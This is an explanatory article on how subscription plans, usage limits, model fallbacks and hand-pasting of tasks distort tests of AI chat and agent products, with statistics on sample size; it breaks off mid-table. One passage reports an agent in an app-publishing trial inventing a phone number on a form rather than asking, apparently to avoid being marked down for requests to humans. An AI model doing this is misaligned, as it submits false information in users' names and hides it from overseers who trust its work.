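Even the same plan and the same menu choice can lead to different models. In early December, OpenAI was moving Chat from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. Subscribers who chose "Latest" and "High" got GPT-6.2 if they had the new menu and GPT-6 if they had the old one. The update left out the top option, which still ran GPT-6 Pro, so someone who paid for Pro and chose the most powerful setting got an older model than a Plus subscriber on Medium. The older model is larger and may well still be better, so a test of the newest model was not necessarily a test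 of the best model on the plan.

Access to Anthropic's best public models, the Fable models, depends on the plan. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives the rules as of November 2026. Free accounts can't use Fable. Pro customers pay for every use with credits on top of the subscription. Max and Ultra customers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable at no extra cost. In July 2026, when Anthropic settled on this arrangement for Fable 5, Pro cost $20 a month and Max $100 or $200, according to Willison (2026). A score for "Claude Pro" could therefore come from Fable with credits or from a cheaper Claude model without them, so the tester has to say which.

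### How hard the model may think

In Chat, Plus subscribers can set reasoning effort no higher than High, while Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts also have Extra High. This limit may not lower Plus scores. In its guide to allowances in Work and Codex, OpenAI warns that higher effort "does not always produce a better result". The guide recommends that people who were happy with Sol at High try Astra at Low or Medium first, and says Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High. If so, losing access to a model can reduce scores more than losing access to an effort level.

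OpenAI gives no scores with this advice, so readers can't tell from it how many points a Plus subscriber loses. The Stanford audit found that effort mostly had small effects, but it used multiple-choice questions. An agent that has to plan twenty steps might gain more from extra thinking.

A tester can at least work out the maximum loss from the Plus limit by checking why tasks failed. According to OpenAI's guide, more effort can't supply missing information or access. Suppose an agent at High completes 80 of 100 tasks, and 12 of the 20 failures happened because a website refused the browser or the customer hadn't attached a file. Extra High could fix only the other eight, so the Plus limit lowers the score on that test by at most eight points. It may not lower the score at all, because Extra High could also fail some tasks that High completed.

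If developers knew which API setting corresponds to each level in the chat menu, they could look up the matching API score. OpenAI's plan page lists the chat levels without API equivalents. In *Which API thinking_effort levels map to GPT-5.2 Pro “Standard” vs “Extended”*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the two chat options meant medium and high in the API, or high and the level above it. The thread closed automatically without an answer.

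The names in Chat and the API have since become more similar. OpenAI now describes Medium in Chat as standard thinking and High as extended thinking, and the API also has "medium" and "high" settings. Pu and colleagues likewise matched Extended Thinking to high effort in their study of health questions. This is a reasonable guess, but a shared name doesn't guarantee the same thinking time in Chat and the API.

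### How much text fits

The size of the context window can decide the result when the customer uploads a long report, or when an agent has worked for an hour and filled the window with web pages and its own notes. It makes no difference to a short question.

In spring 2026, Google gave Gemini users without a plan a context window of 32,000 tokens. AI Plus subscribers had 128,000, and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers had 1 million, or about 1,500 pages of text by Google's estimate. At that rate, the free window holds about 48 pages and the AI Plus window about 190, so a 100-page contract would fit in the AI Plus window but not the free one. Google warns that when the material exceeds the window, the answer may leave out some of the content or miss connections between parts of it, which would look like a fault in the model in test scores.

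ChatGPT's windows depended on the mode as well as the plan. These are the figures for June 2026 from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Instant (tokens) | Thinking, chosen by hand (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 16,000 | Not available |
| Plus and Business | 32,000 | 256,000, half of it for input |
| Pro | 128,000 | 400,000, of which 272,000 for input |

Plus subscribers who selected Thinking from the menu could give ChatGPT far more text than those who left it on Instant. When ChatGPT automatically switched a question from Instant to Thinking, the customer got the extra reasoning but, according to OpenAI's description, not the higher text limit.

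These numbers are also less exact than they look. OpenAI's *Pricing* page from the same month listed the free Instant window as 27,000 tokens, not 16,000. It listed the free plan's usable input as about 12 pages, after subtracting space for hidden instructions, memories and reasoning.

### Which agent features the plan includes

In spring 2026, only the Ultra plan included Gemini Agent, Google's feature for multi-step tasks. Ultra subscribers could make up to 200 agent requests a day and run three tasks at once. A tester on the AI Pro plan could have given Gemini the supplier task, watched it fail to act on any website, and concluded that Google's models were bad at agent work. The plan would have caused that failure, so the accurate entry for the task is "not available" rather than zero.

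The tier also determined how much people could use other agent features. In spring, Google limited screen automation to 5 requests a day without a plan, 12 on AI Plus, 20 on AI Pro and 120 on Ultra. A test that needed 50 requests would have taken ten days on a free account and one day on Ultra.

New features tend to reach the most expensive plan first and cheaper plans later. In May, Google announced that Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock, would come first to Ultra subscribers in the United States. By early December, every paid Google plan included auto browse, which completes tasks in the Chrome browser, but only in the US and India. Google's plan page is unclear about a third feature, Tasks in Gemini. It advertises first access to Tasks as a benefit of Ultra, but also lists some access for AI Plus and AI Pro. Someone testing on AI Pro would have to check the account to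 see whether it has Tasks.

The most expensive option doesn't always have the most features. In June 2026, ChatGPT's apps, memory, image generation and Canvas (its editing pane) worked with GPT-5.5 Thinking but not with the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. A task that needed the customer's connected calendar would therefore have failed on Pro, even though it was the stronger model. Google's Deep Think, a mode for hard problems that only Ultra subscribers had in spring, had a 192,000-token context window, a fifth of what the same subscribers had elsewhere in the app.

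### Limits on use

Usage limits matter more for agents than for chatbots because one agent task can use as much of the allowance as many ordinary questions. Until 17 May 2026, Google allowed a fixed number of prompts, such as 100 a day with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the AI Pro plan and 500 on Ultra. It now limits computing work, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the conversation. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the customer reaches a weekly limit.

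The table shows Google's plans in early December, with the spring figures for comparison.

| Google plan | Price a month | Best model in the Gemini app | Usage compared with Free | Context window, spring (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Chosen automatically | 1× | 32,000 |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2× | 128,000 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4× | 1 million |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 20× or 80× | 1 million |

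Limits based on computing work are fairer to customers with small requests, but they make a test harder to plan because nobody can predict how many tasks an account will get through. Hard tasks use up the allowance fastest. In the first week, some customers ran out after a few complex prompts with large files. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google responded by capping how much of the allowance a single Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt could use, and that failed requests don't count.

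OpenAI publishes estimated message limits for Work and Codex, but stresses that they are not guarantees. In late 2026, a Plus subscriber could send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in each five-hour window if the agent ran on their own computer. The range for GPT-6 Luna was 350 to 3,000. If a tester has 100 tasks that each take one message to Astra, the last batch can start 10 hours after the first at 45 messages per window. At 5 per window, it starts after 95 hours, and a weekly limit may stop the test before then. In November, OpenAI gave Business customers with a Standard seat 15 messages a month to its Pro models in Chat. At that rate, the same 100 tasks would run into a seventh month, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

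These limits also change over time. Willison (2026) quotes a July announcement in which OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro. OpenAI brought the limit back for Plus in August but not for Pro, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026).

For about a month, even two accounts on the same plan at the same price could have different allowances. When OpenAI reopened its $200 Pro plan to new customers in autumn 2026, it gave them half the allowance of existing subscribers. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, anyone with an active subscription between 22 and 29 September could keep the old allowance until 29 October. OpenAI then cancelled the cut, and a later version of the page says that the lower allowance has doubled to match the higher one.

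Usage limits affect test results indirectly, through what testers do to stay under them. Some testers run fewer tasks, which makes the result less certain. Others choose a smaller model or a lower effort setting, so the score shows what customers would get if they limited their usage in the same way. If testers spread the test over several days, the product may change partway through.

### What happens at the limit

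When the allowance runs out, the products behave in different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for a test.

When a subscriber reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT's Chat mode often continues with another model. In October 2026, and still in early December, the $200 Pro plan fell back from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which changes both the model and the effort level in the middle of a test. In June, ChatGPT moved Plus and Go subscribers to a "mini" model after 160 messages in three hours. In spring, Gemini let customers who had reached the limit on its Thinking or Pro models continue the same conversation with Fast, its quick everyday model.

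Work and Codex share one allowance, and switching models doesn't restore it. The customer can wait, buy credits or use a saved reset (a one-time refill). Claude subscribers on Max or Ultra who have used up their share on Fable can pay for credits or move to another Claude model. A test on these products is therefore more likely to stop than to change without the tester noticing. An interruption is inconvenient, but it doesn't affect results that are already finished.

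An automatic switch to a weaker model distorts the test result more. Suppose a tester runs 100 equally difficult tasks in one week. The preferred model answers the first 60 and gets 42 right (70 percent). Then the allowance runs out, and a weaker model answers the other 40 and gets 20 right (50 percent). The tester reports 62 percent, which is neither model's success rate. A customer who sends one such task a day would stay within the allowance and could expect about 70 percent.

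The score also depends on the length of the test. With 60 tasks, the same tester would have reported 70 percent. With 200 tasks, the weaker model would have answered 140, and the score would have been 56 percent. Lengthening this test moves the score further from what the preferred model can do, although a longer test normally gives a more accurate result.

A single score can also mislead customers comparing products. If a rival product has no fallback and completes 65 percent of tasks throughout, it wins the published comparison by three points. A customer with ten tasks a week would still have been better off with the losing product, at 70 percent, while a customer with 200 tasks a week should buy the rival. Both could have worked this out if the tester had reported the 70 and 50 percent rates separately.

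Scores alone don't reliably reveal the switch to a weaker model. With 60 tasks before the switch and 40 after, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 10 points. A true drop of 20 points could easily show up as 5, which most people would attribute to chance. The tester therefore has to record the model's name with every answer, where the product displays it. Randomizing the task order also helps, because if all the spreadsheet tasks come last, the weaker model gets them and the tester will conclude that the product is bad at spreadsheets.

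### "Default settings" over time

Many testers leave every setting on its default to see what an ordinary customer sees. That's a sensible aim, but the company chooses the defaults, and they can differ by account and by day.

Until mid-September 2025, ChatGPT Plus subscribers who selected GPT-5 Thinking got a level of thinking that OpenAI called Extended. OpenAI then added a menu for thinking time and made a shorter level, Standard, the default. Its release note, preserved in Devicebase's *Voice Updates* (2025), is dated 17 September. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reported that users had complained about slow answers. Two testers who used GPT-5 Thinking on the default setting of a Plus account, one on 16 September and one on 18 September, would have tested different amounts of thinking under the same model name. The second would probably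 have got quicker answers and somewhat worse results on hard questions, though OpenAI gave no figure for the loss.

The menu was available only on the website at first, and in June 2026 the level a customer chose there still didn't carry over to the phone app. Once a customer picks Extended, ChatGPT also uses it for later questions, so a tester who borrows a colleague's account may not be on the default level.

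Sometimes the default setting lets software choose a model for each question. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an automatic switch that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the switch had been broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. Tests of the default setting while it was broken therefore reflected the fault as well as the model's ability.

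Usage limits also changed during this period. OpenAI at first sharply cut paying customers' quota of reasoning requests, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. After criticism, it raised the quota to 3,000 messages a week, after which users were automatically switched to the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini. OpenAI called the increase temporary. Reviews from the launch weeks therefore describe several versions of the same product.

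ChatGPT still routes some questions automatically. In June 2026 it could move a question from Instant to Thinking, and it didn't always show the switch when the reasoning was brief. Business accounts have a setting called Higher intelligence that controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning while the menu still shows Instant. OpenAI noted in September that the model behind Instant on Enterprise accounts can change as newer ones arrive. A tester who writes "GPT-6, Instant" may have collected a mixture of quick and reasoned answers. Customers get this mixture too, so the average is meaningful, but developers can't use it to determine how the model performs at a fixed level of effort.

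### What the top tier buys, and for whom

Some testers buy the most expensive plan to avoid these complications, and it does remove several of them. In early December 2026, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber had Extra High effort and GPT-6 Pro in Chat, and no five-hour limit in Work or Codex. A Google AI Ultra subscriber had Carbon in the Gemini app and up to 20 times the usage of AI Pro. With more allowance, a test is more likely to finish on the model it started with.

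OpenAI says a Pro subscription doesn't include unlimited use of GPT-6 Pro. Even the $500 plan, which adds a faster mode, has a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages. No plan shows customers the hidden instructions or keeps the defaults from changing. Google says it may change limits without notice when demand is high. It restricts people without an AI Pro or Ultra plan first, but subscribers to those plans can still be restricted.

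The result then describes what someone paying $100 or more a month gets. It will tend to overstate how well cheaper plans do, and by how much depends on the task. The plan hardly matters for a short question that every model gets right, but a cheaper plan may be unable to handle a 300-page document or a job that needs an agent.

A test on a consumer subscription doesn't automatically show what companies get. An employee with a Business Standard seat can select the same GPT-6 Pro as a Pro subscriber, but with only 15 messages a month, they will do most of their work with other models. Developers who call the API pay for each use instead of subscribing to a plan. Anthropic, for example, charges its standard rates for Fable to both API customers and enterprises on usage-based contracts. These customers can't learn anything about Fable from a test on a $20 Claude plan without credits, but a test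 on Max at least covers the same model.

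## Entering tasks by hand

Someone testing a consumer plan often has to enter every task by hand, which means pasting the text, attaching the files, waiting, and saving the output. This limits the number of tasks, and the tester can make mistakes or help the agent without meaning to. A test that the data company Toloka published in November 2025 is a useful example because it describes the procedure in some detail and covers speed and price as well as quality.

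### Toloka's 94 tasks

Toloka sells Tendem, a service in which an AI agent does the routine work and human experts take over when it gets stuck and check the result. Chernyshev, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Tendem*, compared the service with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent product at the time, and with freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork. They had practitioners write 94 tasks like those clients post on freelance sites: 28 in operations, 24 in marketing, 22 in analysis and 20 in sales. Each task came with clear acceptance criteria and any files it needed.

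The Toloka team pasted each task's text into the public websites of ChatGPT and Upwork. It bought the highest subscription tier where one existed, to get the best models and the loosest limits, and left ChatGPT Agent on its default settings. On Upwork it hired a freelancer separately for each task, preferring the cheapest candidate with a job-success rating above 80 percent or a promising newcomer. One expert per task then graded the results without seeing which system produced them. "Good" meant ready to deliver, "Mediocre" meant needing some edits, and "Bad" meant needing substantial rework.

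| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (%) | 74.5 | 53.2 | 40.4 |
| Mediocre (%) | 16.0 | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Bad (%) | 8.5 | 21.3 | 36.2 |
| Declined (%) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Median total time (hours) | 16.4 | 35.0 | 0.1 |
| Average total time (hours) | 25.7 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Median price | $32.00 | $50.00 | Not given |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | Not given |

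ChatGPT Agent took about six minutes on a typical task, and Tendem took most of a day. Toloka gives no price for ChatGPT Agent because customers pay for a subscription, not for each task. If one month of a $200 plan covered the whole test, each task cost about $2 and each Good result about $5, compared with about $93 per Good result from Tendem and $90 from Upwork at the average prices in the table. The $5 excludes the cost of reading all 94 ChatGPT results to find the 38 Good ones, which could easily exceed the subscription price. Still, price and speed are the main reasons to choose an agent without human help, and a comparison that gives no price for it omits one of them.

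Toloka's procedure specifies several things that many tests leave vague. All three contestants got the same brief, the graders didn't know whose work they were reading, and ChatGPT Agent ran as the product itself, with its own browser and tools. But readers can't tell from "default settings" which model or reasoning effort ChatGPT Agent used, and the defaults change over time. Toloka reports one result per task, so readers can't tell which failed tasks would have succeeded on a second try. Each task also had only one grader, so readers can't check how often two graders would have agreed, although Toloka says it spot-checked a large share of the grades.

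The biggest gap in Toloka's description is how its staff handled follow-up questions. Tendem's agent normally begins by asking the client targeted questions, and a freelancer can ask questions too. Toloka doesn't say whether its staff answered them, or what they did if ChatGPT Agent asked something. If the staff answered Tendem and the freelancers but took ChatGPT Agent's first output, some of the difference in scores came from how the staff ran the test.

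Toloka also ran this test of its own product. Its *Tendem introduces a new standard for getting work done better and faster* (2025) announced Tendem on 18 November, the same month as the test, and its *Introducing Tendem* presents the 94 tasks as proof of the product's performance. Toloka chose the tasks, the graders and the rule for hiring freelancers. The results could still be right, and anyone can grade them again because Toloka published the tasks and every system's output. Tendem's 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent is probably too large for any one of Toloka's choices to explain. The 21-point lead over freelancers is less secure, because clients willing to pay more than the lowest acceptable bid might have got better work.

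### The same company's scripted test

Nobody had to paste in tasks by hand for Toloka's second comparison. The team ran Tendem's AI agent, without human experts, on three public benchmarks and scored it with the official scripts. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions, and GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant. For the ten rival systems, Toloka used the scores their makers had reported.

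| Benchmark | Tendem's agent alone, run by Toloka (%) | ChatGPT Agent, reported by OpenAI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| HLE | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| GAIA | 78.2 | No score |

Chernyshev and colleagues say they copied the scores to be fair to the rivals, which has some merit because vendors have good reason to publish results from their best configuration. They also warn that the setups may differ. BrowseComp uses the live web, so runs months apart search different content. HLE is meant to be run without browsing, but many vendors report scores with web tools.

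"ChatGPT Agent" therefore means the product on default settings in the hand-run test, but whatever configuration OpenAI chose to report in the same document's benchmark table. On the benchmarks, Tendem's agent was about as good as ChatGPT Agent, so the human experts may account for nearly all of Tendem's 34-point lead on the 94 freelance tasks. Confirming this would require a run of Tendem's agent alone on those tasks, and Toloka gives no such result. Nobody ran ChatGPT Agent on the tasks by script either, so the test can't show how much the pasting itself affected the results.

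### Why testers paste at all

Testers sometimes enter tasks by hand because there is no API. Toloka wanted to measure what a customer experiences, including the wait before work starts, and a freelancer has no API. Agent products can also exist for months as websites before their makers offer them to developers. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) tested agents that research a topic and write an article about it. It collected articles from six products, including those of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, through their web services. Google then released a newer research agent with an API, and the paper used the API for that one. The two Google entries therefore differ in both model and access route, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to either alone.

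Other testers choose the website because they are studying what consumers see, and API results can differ. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, compared the sources that assistants displayed on their websites and through their APIs. The two differed in whether they displayed sources at all and in which sites appeared.

Website tests can also be automated. Wang and colleagues used a browser extension for *GIScholarBench* (2026), a test of overconfidence in questions about geographic research. The extension read prompts from a file, submitted them one after another to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and saved each answer as it arrived. The testers could resume an interrupted session where it had stopped. This method works well for short text questions, but an agent task that needs four attachments and a login halfway through is harder to automate.

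The terms of service are another obstacle. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". Its *Business terms* prohibit extracting data by any method other than those the API permits. For Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI says it may temporarily restrict an account while it looks into possible misuse and will restore access if it finds no violation. The Enterprise rules also forbid sharing an account, so three people who divide up the pasting need three accounts, each with its own defaults and stored context.

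In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to give outside testers legal safe harbours, which are promises not to act against good-faith testing that would otherwise break the companies' terms. They have safety testing in mind, but the same protection would let testers of ordinary office tasks stop entering those tasks by hand.

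### Other agent tests through web interfaces

*Tendem* states that its testers pasted the tasks in by hand. Other agent benchmarks have also used the products' websites, but they usually give less detail about who entered the tasks. The most direct comparison is *XBENCH* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark is based on the work of headhunters and marketing firms. It has 50 recruitment tasks, such as finding people who fit a job description, and 50 marketing tasks, each of which asks for influencers to suit an advertising campaign. The researchers ran every product through its web interface in May 2025, with internet search on and no restrictions on how it did the work.

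OpenAI's o3 came first on both sets, with 78.5 points out of 100 on recruitment and 50.8 on marketing, and GPT-4o came last on both. On recruitment, Perplexity's ordinary search scored 64.4, ahead of the company's slower and more elaborate Research mode at 59.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the systems tested, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may have scored its own output too high.

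Because the products and the web both keep changing, scores from different dates can't be compared directly. The group proposes linking them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each product an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and predicts the chance of success as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the task separates strong products from weak ones. Tasks or products that appear in more than one round link the rounds, so a product from 2025 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same ability scale even if they were never given the same test. So far the group has tried this only on a public leaderboard of models, not on agent products.

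*AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the xbench team, comes closer to everyday use. In December 2025, the team gave 104 tasks to four agent products. Manus scored 64.5 out of 100, Genspark 63.5, ChatGPT Agent 62.6 and Minimax Agent 56.2. Sixty-two of the tasks came with attachments, some with as many as ten files, and about a fifth required the agent to revise existing work. When the team generated new tasks by machine, it removed any instruction that required registering an account, logging in or accepting cookies. This makes the test safer and easier to repeat, but it also leaves out the steps where an agent most often needs its user.

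### What the person at the keyboard changes

Hand entry affects a score in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

| What happens during the test | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tester forgets a file, or a pasted table loses its columns | Down |
| The agent asks a question or requests approval, and nobody responds | Down |
| The tester signs in or solves a CAPTCHA for the agent | Up |
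| The tester answers a question with details that weren't in the brief | Up |
| The tester reruns tasks that froze or look broken | Up |
| The product remembers earlier tasks | Either way |
| The test has few tasks, each run once | No consistent direction, but a less certain result |

Pasting errors are usually small, and a careful tester can catch most of them by comparing the saved prompt with the original. They are harder to catch than a script's errors, because a script that drops the second attachment does so every time and somebody notices, while a tired person may drop it only once. Testers can also make mistakes when saving the agent's output. If the agent produces a spreadsheet and a summary, and the tester saves only the spreadsheet, the grader will mark the work as incomplete.

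Reruns can affect a score more than one might expect. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and freezes on another 10. If the tester reruns those 10 because they think freezing isn't the agent's fault, and the agent completes six, the score rises to 66. Both scores are defensible, since a customer would probably try again too, but the tester has to report which one they used. If the tester also reruns tasks where the answer looks poor, the score approaches what the agent would get by counting the better of two attempts at every task.

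Memory of earlier tasks, which ChatGPT Work keeps by default, has the least predictable effect. An agent that has just built one supplier list may do the next one better because it remembers a good directory, or worse because it mixes up the two clients. Turning memory off solves this, but then the test no longer uses the settings most customers have. A tester who wants to keep the defaults can at least shuffle the tasks to keep related ones apart.

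Human help has the largest effect. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system that lets a person briefly take over an agent's computer. Agents working alone failed 36 percent of the time on web tasks with CAPTCHAs. When a person could step in, the success rate rose above 95 percent, as it did in the other two scenarios tested. Each CAPTCHA took the person 15 to 20 seconds. The system's makers reported these figures and chose situations where a takeover helps, so the results don't show how much human help usually raises a score.

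Human help with the substance of the work can matter as much. VentureBeat reported on an Upwork study of more than 300 client projects in which completion rates rose by up to 70 percent when human experts worked with the agents. The 70 percent figure is the best case, and Upwork makes its money from human experts, but it is not surprising that expert help raised completion rates.

A tester can avoid helping the agent by adding an instruction like "do not ask any questions" to each prompt. Every product then gets the same treatment. But an agent that would have asked a sensible question now has to guess, and it no longer gets credit for knowing when to ask.

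### What real users add and lose

A professional tester with a finished brief isn't a typical customer. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use Manus and Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT Agent. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes per task. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The interviewer asked participants what they were thinking but gave no help with the tasks.

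The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and participants generally completed them, but 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator tended to freeze without an error message when this happened, and some people didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their own computer's security settings. A professional tester would have recognised the freeze and either restarted the task or recorded a failure.

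While making slides, Operator repeatedly prompted participants to "Take Over" so they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves. Others broke the job into steps and typed only the first one, which the agent treated as the whole task. When the first result was poor, several participants believed starting again would work better than asking for changes.

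Their prompts also left out details that a good brief would include. One participant asked for slides about bats and got a series of photos with hardly any text, which might suit a bat expert but not someone who had to give a talk. Toloka's practitioners wrote acceptance criteria into every task, so ChatGPT Agent never had to guess this much. Toloka's 40.4 percent is therefore probably too high for novices writing their own prompts.

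Toloka's count of Good results for ChatGPT Agent may understate what a patient customer would get. Of the agent's 94 results, 38 were Good and 18 were Mediocre, meaning they needed only some edits. If one follow-up message had fixed all 18, the agent would have had 56 Good results. The freelancers could also have revised their 24 Mediocre results, so the ranking might not have changed. Still, the decision to stop after one message can matter as much as the choice of product.

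Shome and colleagues measured how usable people found each product, on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't have experts grade the finished work, so their study doesn't show how many points novices lose in such grading. Manus's usability score for slides was 90.6, far above Operator's 69.8, but Operator led for holiday planning, 88.8 to 78.0. These numbers are rough because each group had only 10 to 13 people, but a tester who used only slide tasks would have recommended Manus to people planning holidays.

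### Recording the help

Somebody will have to step in on long tasks, so the sensible approach is to allow interventions and record them. Kapoor and colleagues did this when they had Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, a harness suited to long jobs, build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They counted the run as a success if the app appeared in the store, and it did.

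People had to intervene five times. Four interventions were needed because of Apple's rules, such as a block on automated clicks in a security dialog, or infrastructure problems, such as a crash of the harness software. Only one was due to the agent's own failure. It lost track of where it had stored some login details, asked for help, and then found another way in. An ordinary benchmark would have had to remove the other four obstacles or count them as failures of the agent.

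The researchers recommend recording when, why and how a person steps in. Deciding why takes judgement. They classified the crash as an infrastructure problem but say this is debatable, and a customer who had bought the model and harness as one product would reasonably blame the product. They also did two dry runs, which exposed several faults in the setup. In a hand-run test, five or ten practice tasks could expose similar faults early, such as the website flattening pasted tables.

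Rules about human help can also change what the agent does. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they would judge it partly on avoidable requests for human input. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking, and nobody noticed until they read the logs. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this. Most people who paste tasks into a website look only at the outcome, so they would have missed the made-up number and recorded a success.

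A tester who records each intervention can report several scores from one test. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks alone, another 12 after the tester signs in or solves a CAPTCHA, and another 8 after the tester corrects a mistake. The relevant score is 60 for a customer who leaves the agent unattended, 72 for a company whose own system already has the right logins, and 80 for a customer who supervises it.

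### How many tasks are enough

Toloka reports one significance test, between Tendem and the freelancers, with a p-value of 0.0012. Treating the two sets of 94 results as independent samples gives the same figure, so that is presumably how Toloka calculated it. The same method gives a weaker result for the difference between the freelancers and ChatGPT Agent. The freelancers produced 50 Good results and ChatGPT Agent 38, a difference of 12.8 points. The pooled success rate is 88 out of 188, or 46.8 percent, so the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points and z is about 1.75.

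The test statistic is below the usual threshold of 1.96 (two-sided p = 0.08), so the test doesn't establish that the freelancers did better than ChatGPT Agent. Toloka used a one-sided test, which checks only whether one named side is better and would give p = 0.04 here. Because the conclusion depends on which test is used, it is too weak a basis for a hiring budget.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent level, a tester needs about 2 × p(1 − p) × (2.80 ÷ d)² tasks for each system, where p is the typical success rate. For a success rate near 50 percent and a difference of 3.4 points, the average gap between API and chat in the Stanford audit, a tester needs about 3,400 tasks on each route. At three minutes per task, pasting the chat tasks alone would take 170 hours. With 94 tasks, a tester can count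 on detecting only differences of about 20 points or more.

Pairing can reduce these numbers a lot. When two systems do the same tasks, the tasks that both complete or both fail don't show which is better, so the comparison can rest on the tasks where they disagree. In Toloka's test, if the successes of the freelancers and ChatGPT Agent were unrelated, the freelancers alone would have succeeded on about 30 tasks and ChatGPT Agent alone on about 18. The paired z would then be 12 ÷ √48, or 1.73, practically the same as before. If they disagreed on only 30 tasks and split them 21 to 9, the difference would be significant, with an exact p-value of 0.04. Both cases give the same totals, so a tester should publish the result of every task for every system.

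For a paired test, the number of tasks needed is about D × (2.80 ÷ d)², where D is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree and d is the gap to be detected. If the API and the chat interface disagreed on 10 percent of tasks, detecting a 3.4-point gap would take about 680 tasks instead of 3,400. Even with pairing, a test can be too small to detect differences reliably. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses on 45 hard tasks and calculated that, given how often its runs disagreed, no difference of any size would have had an 80 percent chance of being detected. With 447 tasks, it could detect a 5.2-point difference.

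When tasks earn partial marks, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest detectable difference between two products as 2.80 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the 104 tasks of *AgentIF-OneDay* could detect a gap of about 8 points, but its top three products are within 2 points of one another. *AgentIF-OneDay* nevertheless calls ChatGPT the premier productivity tool because it scored 72.2 points on the work tasks, against 71.9 for Genspark. With the same standard deviation, the 50 recruitment tasks in xbench could detect a gap of about 12 points, and the products in second to seventh place are within about 7. Comparing all ten products on the recruitment tasks involves 45 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the detectable gap to about 17 points.

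Repeat runs average out the agent's luck on each task, but they can't make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and how much from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so its results varied on only the other 35. Inconsistency within tasks made up about a third of the total variance. At that ratio, running every task four times instead of once shrinks the margin of error by only 14 percent, while running four times as many tasks halves it.

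Repeating tasks helps more in a paired comparison of one model on two routes, because each task's difficulty affects both routes equally and cancels out. If the remaining differences between routes were due only to chance, running 170 tasks four times on each route would be as informative as running 680 tasks once. The pasting would take just as long, but only a quarter as many tasks would have to be written, and AgentIF-OneDay reports that one valid task took three hours to design. The benefit is smaller if the gap between routes varies from task to task, as the Stanford audit suggests it does.

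Even a modest number of repeats requires a lot of pasting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, on a benchmark whose total score typically varies by 1.5 points from run to run, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine complete runs of each agent. Nine runs of Toloka's 94 tasks would mean 846 pastes per product, and scores on such a small test would probably vary by more than 1.5 points, which would require more runs. For a single coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect a model upgrade, and between 39 and 113 to tell two agents apart. A buyer who tries two products once each on a favourite task and picks the one that did better is therefore choosing mostly at random.

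## Waiting time and how it changes a score

A tester who pastes in tasks by hand also has to wait for each one to finish. If the test compares speed, the waiting time is itself a result. It can also change the success rate, because a slow agent may run out of time on a task it could have completed.

### Where the time goes

An agent usually calls its model many times during a task. If it makes n calls, the customer's total wait is roughly

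n × (queueing + time to first output + reasoning and writing + tool calls and page loads) + pauses for approval + delivery

where the terms in brackets are averages per step. One extra second per step adds 50 seconds to a task with 50 steps.

| Part of the wait | What an API caller can do about it |
|---|---|
| Queueing for the provider's computers | Shares it, but can pay for steadier service |
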